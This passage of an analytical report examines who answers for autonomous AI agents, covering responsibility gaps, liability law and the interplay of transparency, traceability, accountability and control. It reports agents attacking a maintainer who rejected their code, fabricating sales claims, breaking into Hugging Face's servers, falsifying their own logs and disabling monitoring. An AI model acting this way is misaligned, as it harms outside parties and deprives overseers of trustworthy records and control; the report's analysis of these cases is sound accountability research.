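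Treating the agent as the one who must answer for its actions can also draw attention away from the people behind it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that users increasingly treat AI systems as accountable persons, although the systems have no moral standing. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and other accounts under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

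Defenders of accountable agents could reply that a penalty need not hurt, provided it changes what the agent does. The evidence that penalties do this is mixed. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of sanctioned agents in a simulated town, although they tested only one model and had one main offender, whose prompt encouraged conflict. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reported a more encouraging result for agents that write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the agents fabricated claims at rates of 63–80% even when instructed to be honest. When fabrication reduced their reputation and sales, and a further step had them reflect on the loss, they removed claims they could not support.

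These results are compatible, because a penalty can affect a language model only if it reaches the model, for example through its input or through retraining. Such a penalty works as feedback, which is close to what Cranefield and Oren mean by learning. People also have to design the feedback and check that it works.

Another possibility is to give agents something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can adjust for practical purposes. It suggests making ownerless AI systems subject to sanctions and letting some hold property. An agent with its own deposit could pay for some of the harm it did, even if losing the money didn't change its behaviour. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the parties dealing with an agent narrow its standing after a verified breach and restore it once someone has remedied the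 breach. Narrowing its standing would protect others even if the agent were indifferent to the loss, but it would then work as a form of control. The proposal also attributes the effects to the legal person behind the agent.

Cranefield and Oren make a good case that agents can do much of what accountability requires. An agent whose developer built it to answer questions does not need the threat of punishment to answer them. But the supplier needs more than answers. The invoice agent cannot repay 9,400 euros it does not own, and it cannot decide to stop relying on the checking service without permission to change its own instructions. The retailer can do both, so the supplier still needs the retailer as its account-giver, even if the agent provides most of the account.

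## Can anyone fairly answer for an autonomous agent?

Making the retailer answer to the supplier may be practical, but it isn't obviously fair. Nobody at the retailer chose to pay a fraudster, and nobody at the system provider could have predicted what the agent would do with that particular email. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when someone is harmed and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

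### The argument for a gap

The best-known argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular acts of a machine that learns and acts by itself.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those acts.

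Matthias takes the first premise from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility and illustrates it with ordinary machines. Users learn from an operating manual what a machine will do, which gives them control over it and makes them responsible for using it. Even a candle has a manual, though an unwritten one. You are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

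In some accidents, no one is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

One example is a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias says that putting a human expert in charge of every machine would defeat the machines' purpose, and that giving them up is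 unrealistic.

Unlike these lifts, today's agents normally do not learn as they work, because a language model's weights stay fixed between updates. The invoice agent's behaviour is hard to predict mainly because it plans its own steps and reads text from strangers. The second premise can therefore apply even to agents that do not learn as they work, though for a different reason.

### Responsibility without foresight

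The law often makes people pay for harm they could not foresee or prevent. Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. Many legal systems apply this rule to dangerous animals and defective products. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well.

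Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides a weakness in the argument. The first premise is plausible for blame, since it seems wrong to condemn the finance director for something she could not have known, but it is much less plausible for a duty to pay. The retailer profits from the agent, can insure against its mistakes and decides how to use it, while the supplier can do none of these things. Those seem like good reasons to make the retailer pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

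However, neither doctrine automatically covers AI agents. Strict liability usually applies to particular categories of risk, which do not include paying invoices. Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, which software cannot do because it has no legal duties. A court could extend the doctrine by analogy. It could also treat the agent as a tool, but then the claimant would usually have to prove that the company used it carelessly.

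The supplier in the invoice case can probably avoid this problem by relying on its contract. The retailer promised to pay the supplier, and sending the money to someone else does not normally settle the debt. The responsibility gap matters more to people who have no contract with the agent's deployer, and to the retailer when it tries to recover its loss from the other companies.

Another response to the first premise is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A person of sufficiently high rank would agree to answer for whatever the robot did. The finance director could make a similar commitment when she approves the invoice agent.

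Such a promise can oblige the person who makes it to explain and to pay, but it cannot make them guilty. If you offer to pay for any window that your neighbour's children break, you owe the money when they break one, but you are not to blame for breaking it. There is also a risk that a company will persuade a junior employee with no power over the agent to volunteer.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn against relying on compensation alone, because a rich company may find it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them. Liability also doesn't cover risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm. They want professionals to feel responsible for preventing harm even when no court would hear about it.

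### What people do foresee and control

The second premise is true of particular acts, but people control a great deal before an agent acts. The retailer chose to use an agent, to let it read messages from outside the company, and to give it permission both to change bank details and to send money.

People can also foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. The finance director could not have known that this email would arrive, but fraudsters have long sent companies false bank details. Courts often require only this general foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not.

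Matthias anticipates part of this objection, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts will perform well is useless for deciding who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that any particular lift will. But the statistic is useful for deciding whether someone took an unreasonable risk. If the checking service wrongly confirms one changed account in a thousand, and the retailer processes 500 changes a year, the retailer should expect about one wrong confirmation every two years. It cannot know which one will be wrong, but it can use the error rate to decide whether to telephone suppliers before paying.

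Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that a car company's manager may deserve blame for putting a vehicle on public roads after learning that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, who have less power over management's decisions.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but treats this as a separate point. It seems central for AI agents, because humans decide much of what people want a provider to answer for, including what it tested, what it told customers and which permissions it recommended.

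This does not eliminate the gap. The retailer might test the agent thoroughly, phone every supplier and delay every first payment to a changed account, and still lose money to a kind of fraud nobody had seen before. It would then be hard to find anyone who deserved blame. The second premise is therefore too broad, but it is true of some accidents.

### Whether the remaining gaps are acceptable

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such accidents will happen but deny that they are a new moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise this position, society should reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. If the failure rate is as low as technologically feasible, an accident for which nobody is to blame is acceptable.

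Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for AI. There is no figure for how many fraudulent emails an agent should resist, as there is for how much weight a bridge should bear. They also worry that "technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly conclude that they did everything expected of them. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions of other doctors, partly because a profession's standards may reflect its own interests.

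The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs or fails somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may make a defensible decision and still face guilt or public anger. Leaving some of these decisions to a machine could spare people that burden.

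One objection is that somebody still has to choose the machine's criteria, such as whether to favour younger patients. The burden may move to a committee that never meets the patients, though that might still be an improvement, since a committee can deliberate calmly and in public. Danaher's argument also covers only tragic choices, so it does not help the retailer, whose choice between the supplier and a fraudster was not tragic.

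### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A new kind of fraud defeats every reasonable precaution |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | A finance employee cannot tell the supplier why its account number changed |
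| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A city council cannot tell a resident why its agent stopped a benefit payment |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware, able and motivated to prevent harm | Engineers know the agent never telephones suppliers but assume that warning the retailer is not their job |

Matthias's argument concerns only the first of these. A company can close the others without settling whether anyone is to blame, for example by training its engineers to report weaknesses. One proposal is to design the whole system, including the people and institutions around it, for meaningful human control.

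They also point out that explaining an accident afterwards does not show that anyone could have prevented it. Conversely, someone may deserve blame for deploying a system that nobody can explain, if they knew how little anyone understood it. Explainability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for culpability.

### Blame for the nearest person

Even when nobody deserves blame, people may look for someone to punish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator often takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

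One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on them hides how automation had reduced the pilots' practice at manual flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

Suppose the fraudulent invoice had been for 12,000 euros, so that a finance employee had to approve it. The screen shows that the checking service has confirmed the account, and this is the 200th request that day. If she clicks "approve", the log will contain only her name. Yet most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved a dangerous command, so the retailer could have predicted that an employee would eventually make this mistake.

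Matthias's concern that nobody may deserve the blame is compatible with Elish's concern that somebody will get it anyway. Adding a human approver can make both problems worse, because it gives a company someone to blame without giving that person the time or information to prevent the harm.

### What courts have decided

Courts have not readily accepted the idea that software should answer for itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website correctly said that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

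The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, so it had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

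The case is well known, but its significance for autonomous agents is limited. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and it found the airline itself careless, so it did not have to decide what happens when nobody is at fault. The chatbot also only gave information and did not plan or carry out a transaction.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The case was about published statements, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a deployer to distance itself from an agent's emails and payments.

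### California's ban on one defence

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026.

The section does not by itself make anyone liable. A claimant must still establish an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

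The exception for foreseeability revives part of Matthias's argument. A company can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, though it can't argue that it is not liable because the agent acted by itself. The more surprising the agent's behaviour, the harder it is to tell these two arguments apart, and judges will have to decide how to distinguish them. In its suit against OpenAI over an attack by the company's agents, California alleges that harm was foreseeable, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026.

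### Product liability in the European Union

The EU has moved further from fault-based liability. Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

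A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Matthias directly in the case of a lift that injured somebody after learning a dangerous behaviour.

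The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very difficult when the defendant has all the technical records. The directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. In certain situations, the court must also presume part of the claimant's case.

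| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
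| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but proving that nobody could have discovered the defect is harder than proving that the manufacturer itself did not know of it.

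The directive would not help the supplier in the invoice case, because the supplier is a company and its only harm is a shortfall of 9,400 euros. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A family, for example, might have a claim against the maker of an agent that destroyed its photographs.

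A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It would have let businesses as well as individuals bring claims based on fault. In some circumstances courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Fault-based claims over AI agents therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

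### The British regulator's position

Regulators can also refuse to accept autonomy as an excuse. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, director of technology regulation at the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), as saying on 8 October that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had stated in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems.

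The ICO made the October statement while asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) describes reports that some agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems. Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that these are enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The ICO's position also concerns compliance with data protection law, so it does not settle who must compensate a supplier for a lost payment.

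### Several companies and one harm

Rejecting the excuse that "the agent did it" is easier than deciding which company should answer instead. UK data protection law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, joint controllers make those decisions together, and a processor acts on a controller's behalf. If the invoice agent handled a self-employed supplier's bank details, the retailer would probably be a controller. The vendor of the checking service might be a processor if it only followed instructions, but it might also be a controller if it kept the details to improve its own product.

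According to Mondaq, the ICO recognises that this is difficult when agents from several vendors work together. The ICO asked who counts as the controller in a call for evidence that closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

Without the supplier's contract, liability law would determine how the loss is divided. If a court assigned half the fault to the retailer, 30% to the checking service's vendor and 20% to the system provider, their shares of the 9,400 euros would be 4,700, 2,820 and 1,880 euros. Under joint and several liability, the supplier could collect the full amount from the retailer, which would then have to try to recover 4,700 euros from the other two. If each company owed only its own share and the vendor were bankrupt, the supplier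 would lose 2,820 euros.

The EU's revised directive imposes joint and several liability, which extends to the manufacturer of a defective component if the component was integrated into the product, or connected to it, within the main manufacturer's control. That includes connections the main manufacturer authorised or consented to. This is straightforward if the system provider built the checking service into its agent. It is less clear if the agent found the service through an open protocol and began using it during a task. Supporting the protocol might count as consent to every such connection, or to none of them.

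In the United States, the companies that train models may be the hardest to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. One likely reason is that a developer usually has no contract with the person harmed and did not choose the agent's tools or permissions, so it can blame the deployer's decisions. The deployer can reply that it had no way to inspect the model. California's statute allows both arguments because it keeps evidence of other parties' fault admissible.

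These gaps matter more if governments rely on lawsuits instead of regulation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House favours this approach, while experts warn that existing American law may not cover agents that go rogue. Congress is drafting bills. Weil (2026) also argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law needs to change before liability can rein in these agents.

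Responsibility is least settled when every company was careful. Two agents might each pass their tests and follow their instructions, yet cause a loss through an interaction that neither company had reason to test. Rules for dividing fault do not help if no company was at fault, and a claimant may not be able to show that either product was defective. Lawmakers could make the deployer pay regardless, since it chose to connect the agents and can buy insurance, or require the industry to finance a compensation fund. Companies can also allocate such losses among themselves by contract, but their contracts do not bind anyone who did not sign them.

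## Does having one of the four guarantee another?

Having one of the four properties does not guarantee having any of the others. For example, if the law made deployers pay for every loss their agents caused, a retailer whose invoice agent paid the wrong account would have to compensate the supplier even if nobody found out why the agent did it. The retailer would be accountable for a payment that nobody could trace. This matters to anyone who buys or regulates an agent, because a company may present good logs or thorough documentation as if they established the other properties too.

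### Guaranteed, required or merely helpful

One property is sufficient for another if having the first guarantees the second, and necessary if the second cannot exist without the first. A driving licence, for example, is necessary for driving legally but not sufficient, because the car must also be roadworthy. A map is often helpful but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Checking whether each of the four properties guarantees each of the others also tests whether any of them is necessary for another. For example, if transparency were necessary for control, having control would guarantee transparency. There are twelve ordered pairs to check, and one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

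| Having this | Does it secure this? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Traceability | The system provider publishes the agent's instructions and test results, but nobody records individual payments |
| Transparency | Accountability | The provider openly describes the fault that misled the agent, but the supplier has no right to demand anything from it |
| Transparency | Control | An employee watches the payment go out on a screen with no stop button |
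| Traceability | Transparency | The checking service keeps a complete record that nobody outside the company may read |
| Traceability | Accountability | The log leads to whoever set the payment threshold, but nobody is entitled to question that person |
| Traceability | Control | The log records the transfer perfectly, after the money has gone |
| Accountability | Transparency | The retailer explains the payment to its auditor in confidence, and the supplier learns nothing |
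| Accountability | Traceability | A court orders the retailer to pay the supplier, although the logs no longer exist |
| Accountability | Control | The retailer has to answer for the payment but cannot recall it |
| Control | Transparency | The agent runs in a sealed test environment, and nobody understands how it chooses its actions |
| Control | Traceability | The retailer can shut the agent down at any moment but keeps no logs |
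| Control | Accountability | A fraudster directs a scam agent from a place that nobody can find |

Despite these counterexamples, most of the four properties help one another. Accountability comes closest to guaranteeing another property, transparency, because an account-giver must explain its conduct to its forum. But the explanation may be confidential, and it may cover a single payment without revealing much about how the agent works.

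### Access, explanations and consequences

Jonathan Fox, who studies public institutions, concludes in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. Transparency is supposed to make institutions behave better through shame, but people who feel no shame can ignore being exposed. It is more useful to ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions.

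Fox distinguishes three capacities that people often conflate: giving access to information, demanding explanations, and imposing sanctions or securing compensation. Access to information is transparency, and it need not involve accountability. Sanctions and compensation are only accountability. The two concepts overlap when an institution has to explain itself, because the explanation both informs people and is a way of answering to them.

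Transparency and accountability each have a weaker and a stronger form. Transparency is "opaque" if the information an institution releases does not reveal how it really behaves, and "clear" if it is reliable and does reveal this. Accountability is "soft" if the institution only has to answer questions, and "hard" if it may also face consequences.

If the checking service in the invoice case published only a page about its commitment to accuracy, that would be opaque transparency. If it published how often it wrongly confirms an account, the transparency would be clear, and customers could ask why the figure was so high. If it had to reply, it would be accountable in the soft sense, which Bovens would not count as accountability. It would be accountable in the hard sense only if, say, the contract entitled customers to compensation for a false confirmation.

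Fox's article mainly analyzes concepts, so it does not establish how often disclosure works. In *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, written for an anti-corruption helpdesk, Zúñiga (2018) reviews later evidence and reports that transparency is a precondition of accountability in some cases. The connection depends on how far people design the two to support each other. For agents, that could mean deciding who may ask questions about a log when deciding what goes into it.

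### Records without a forum, and liability without records

Traceability does not guarantee accountability. Liu and Xu, in their chapter on human-controllable AI, call traceability central to accountability, but they go too far in arguing that detailed decision logs ensure responsibility can be precisely assigned when something goes wrong. A perfect log might show that the checking service gave a false reply at 14:02 and that the finance director had set the payment threshold in March, but somebody would still have to judge whether relying on the service was careless. If the vendor's contract excluded claims and no regulator supervised the vendor, it could accept the log as accurate and still do nothing.

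Liability can also exist without any reconstruction. To prove the debt, the supplier needs the contract, the invoice and evidence that no money arrived, but doesn't need to know how the agent works. Strict liability makes reconstruction less important in some cases where there is no contract, though claimants usually still have to connect the harm to the product. Florida included a strict liability claim in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

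Accountability does seem to require a minimal kind of traceability, however, because someone has to know whose agent acted. The supplier knows this from its contract, but a stranger harmed by an anonymous agent cannot call anyone to account until a record or an admission shows whose agent it was. Finding that out is usually much easier than finding out why the agent acted.

Accountability also gives only indirect control. Cranefield and Oren cite several writers who consider control the main purpose of accountability. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, and failure could lead to a trial and even exile or death. This probably made them more careful, but the assembly could not undo what they had already done. Similarly, the supplier's threat to sue may change how the retailer handles next month's payments, but it will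 not bring back the payment already sent.

Accountability can even make control worse. Cranefield and Oren mention research suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more wary of change and take fewer risks. A nervous finance director might demand human approval of every payment, which would look responsible but leave the reviewers too tired to notice a fraud.

### Whether control needs transparency

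Liu and Xu argue that "without transparency, humans cannot control AI", where transparency means that people can see a system's design logic, data sources and operation. Their evidence is an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women. They argue that people could not spot the bias quickly because nobody had adequately disclosed the training data or how the tool selected features from it. Amazon eventually halted the tool.

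This example supports the weaker claim that a lack of information can delay the use of control without making control impossible. Amazon presumably could have halted its own tool at any time but needed a reason to do so. Comparing how the tool rated men and women with similar qualifications could have provided one, even if nobody understood the tool's design.

Another example in the same chapter counts against the strong claim. Liu and Xu recommend that surgical robots have an emergency pause button that overrides the system. A surgeon who sees the robot's arm moving towards the wrong place can press the button without knowing why the arm moved. A spending limit also works regardless of what is happening inside the model, and people have more reason to confine an agent when they understand it less.

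Their view is more convincing when control means directing a system rather than limiting or stopping it. They describe a judge whose AI tool recommends a heavy sentence. The judge can reject the recommendation without an explanation from the tool, but cannot properly assess it without knowing whether it is based on the circumstances of the crime, earlier convictions or something else. Likewise, the retailer can shut down the invoice agent without understanding it, but to correct it, the retailer has to know that the agent accepts any reply from the checking service. Otherwise, the retailer may rewrite the wrong instruction.

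Reversing an action also depends on traceability. The retailer can restore the supplier's bank details only if it knows what they were before the agent changed them.

People almost always need some information to control an agent deliberately, but often much less than Liu and Xu's definition of transparency includes. A deployer setting limits has to know what the agent's tools can do, and an employee deciding whether to stop the agent needs some sign of trouble, but neither necessarily needs to know how the model works. Transparency also doesn't guarantee control, because an employee who can see that something is wrong may have no way to stop the agent.

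### The invoice case with one property missing

Suppose the retailer has all four properties. The supplier and the finance staff receive a clear notice whenever the agent changes bank details. Linked logs at the retailer and the checking service cover every step. The retailer holds the first payment to a changed account for a day and can cancel it. Contracts give the supplier a claim against the retailer, and the retailer a claim against the checking service's vendor.

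The fraud would then probably fail, because the supplier would report the false account and the retailer would cancel the payment. The table removes one property at a time and keeps the other three in place as far as possible.

| Missing property | The retailer can no longer | The supplier can no longer | A court can no longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Recognise during the hold that it should cancel the payment | Warn the retailer before the money goes | Follow the records without an expert to interpret them |
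| Traceability | Show whether the vendor's reply or its own agent was at fault | Find out how its account number came to change | Divide the loss between the companies with much confidence |
| Accountability | Make the vendor explain its reply or share the loss | Insist on an answer or on its money | Give a remedy, because nobody has a claim |
| Control | Cancel this payment or prevent the next one | Stop the payment by warning the retailer | Usefully order the retailer to change what the agent does |

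Without transparency, the retailer can still cancel the payment, but the day passes and nobody does so because nobody has noticed the fraud.

The loss of traceability hurts the retailer much more than the supplier. The supplier can still prove that it is owed 9,400 euros. The retailer may have to bear the whole amount, instead of the 4,700 euros it bore in the earlier example, where a court divided the fault. The retailer therefore has a selfish reason to keep good logs, but less reason to send suppliers useful notices unless somebody can hold it to account.

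Without accountability, the warning and the hold still stop the fraud that day. But if a fraud gets past them, the supplier has to rely on the retailer's goodwill. The protection may also deteriorate over time if nobody at the retailer has to justify neglecting it.

Without control, everyone can see the money going out but cannot stop it. The supplier can still claim what it is owed, and investigators can explain exactly what happened, but the agent may make the same mistake the next day.

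### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The aftermath helps distinguish the four properties because each was present to some degree, but different organisations had them at different times.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later published its own report. It also let in two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay for the assessment.

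This was fairly clear transparency in Fox's sense, but OpenAI set its limits. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and agreed with METR on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

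METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, where the *Brief independent investigation* also appeared, one reader criticised OpenAI's terms. The reader wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access and independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

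METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, then added many more after METR pointed out gaps. To check how complete the larger set was, METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

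However, about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, since the entries were false when they were written. METR had far too much text to read, so it relied heavily on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR did not notice any lies from the agents it used, but was not confident that it would have.

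Even this detailed reconstruction provided only partial traceability. It linked the attack to particular agents, their instructions and the messages they exchanged. But none of the seven questions covered who at OpenAI had authorised the tests or decided which safeguards were adequate. The investigation also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to do so, which could take weeks or months.

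According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Hugging Face therefore controlled access to its servers without knowing whose agents were attacking them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that control is impossible without transparency, although Hugging Face did have to notice the intrusion first.

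OpenAI was in nearly the opposite position. It was running the agents and presumably could have ended the tests, but it did not yet know that the agents were responsible for the attack. Its control may also have been incomplete, since METR notes that agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out. The transcripts helped investigators in August, but they did not enable OpenAI to stop the attack in time.

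METR could question OpenAI but could not compel it to answer or impose consequences. State attorneys general have more power. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, a group of them asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant records. This was a sensible first step, because a forum cannot examine records that no longer exist. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served its own in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

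California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The case therefore seems to depend more on what OpenAI knew and did beforehand than on which agent did what.

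Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. If the suit succeeds, OpenAI will face hard accountability. The order would also give the court some control over OpenAI's future testing, but none over what happened in July.

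Bonta alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, describes "an extensive and transparent effort" that included publishing technical and independent reports. Both could be partly right. OpenAI revealed a great deal about how its agents behaved, but METR's investigation left out the safeguards, which are central to the suit.

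Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. Transparency helped accountability here, but companies may publish less if they expect their disclosures to be used in lawsuits. Pusateri complains that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their agents had hacked companies during tests. Subpoenas make it less of a problem if companies publish less, because they can reach information that a company would prefer not to publish.

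A forum that obtains records by subpoena still has to understand them. Fiona Phillips, who leads the AI and cyber security practice at Marks & Clerk, told the International Bar Association that governments lack the technical expertise and inside knowledge they need to hold developers to account. METR's investigators were specialists, and they still used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to get through the material in six days. A state attorney general with the same files would need a similar budget or much more time, and might hesitate to use the defendant's model to review the evidence.

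## How ethical principles and standards group the four

None of the four properties guarantees another, so a set of principles that puts two of them under one heading can mislead its users. A company may appear to satisfy the heading by providing one property while neglecting the other. The best-known frameworks also group the four differently. They differ most on traceability, which comes under transparency in one text, accountability in another and safety in a third.

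### Where each framework puts them

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements and has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability here mainly means documenting the data, processes and algorithms behind a system's decisions. Accountability is a separate requirement that includes auditing and redress.

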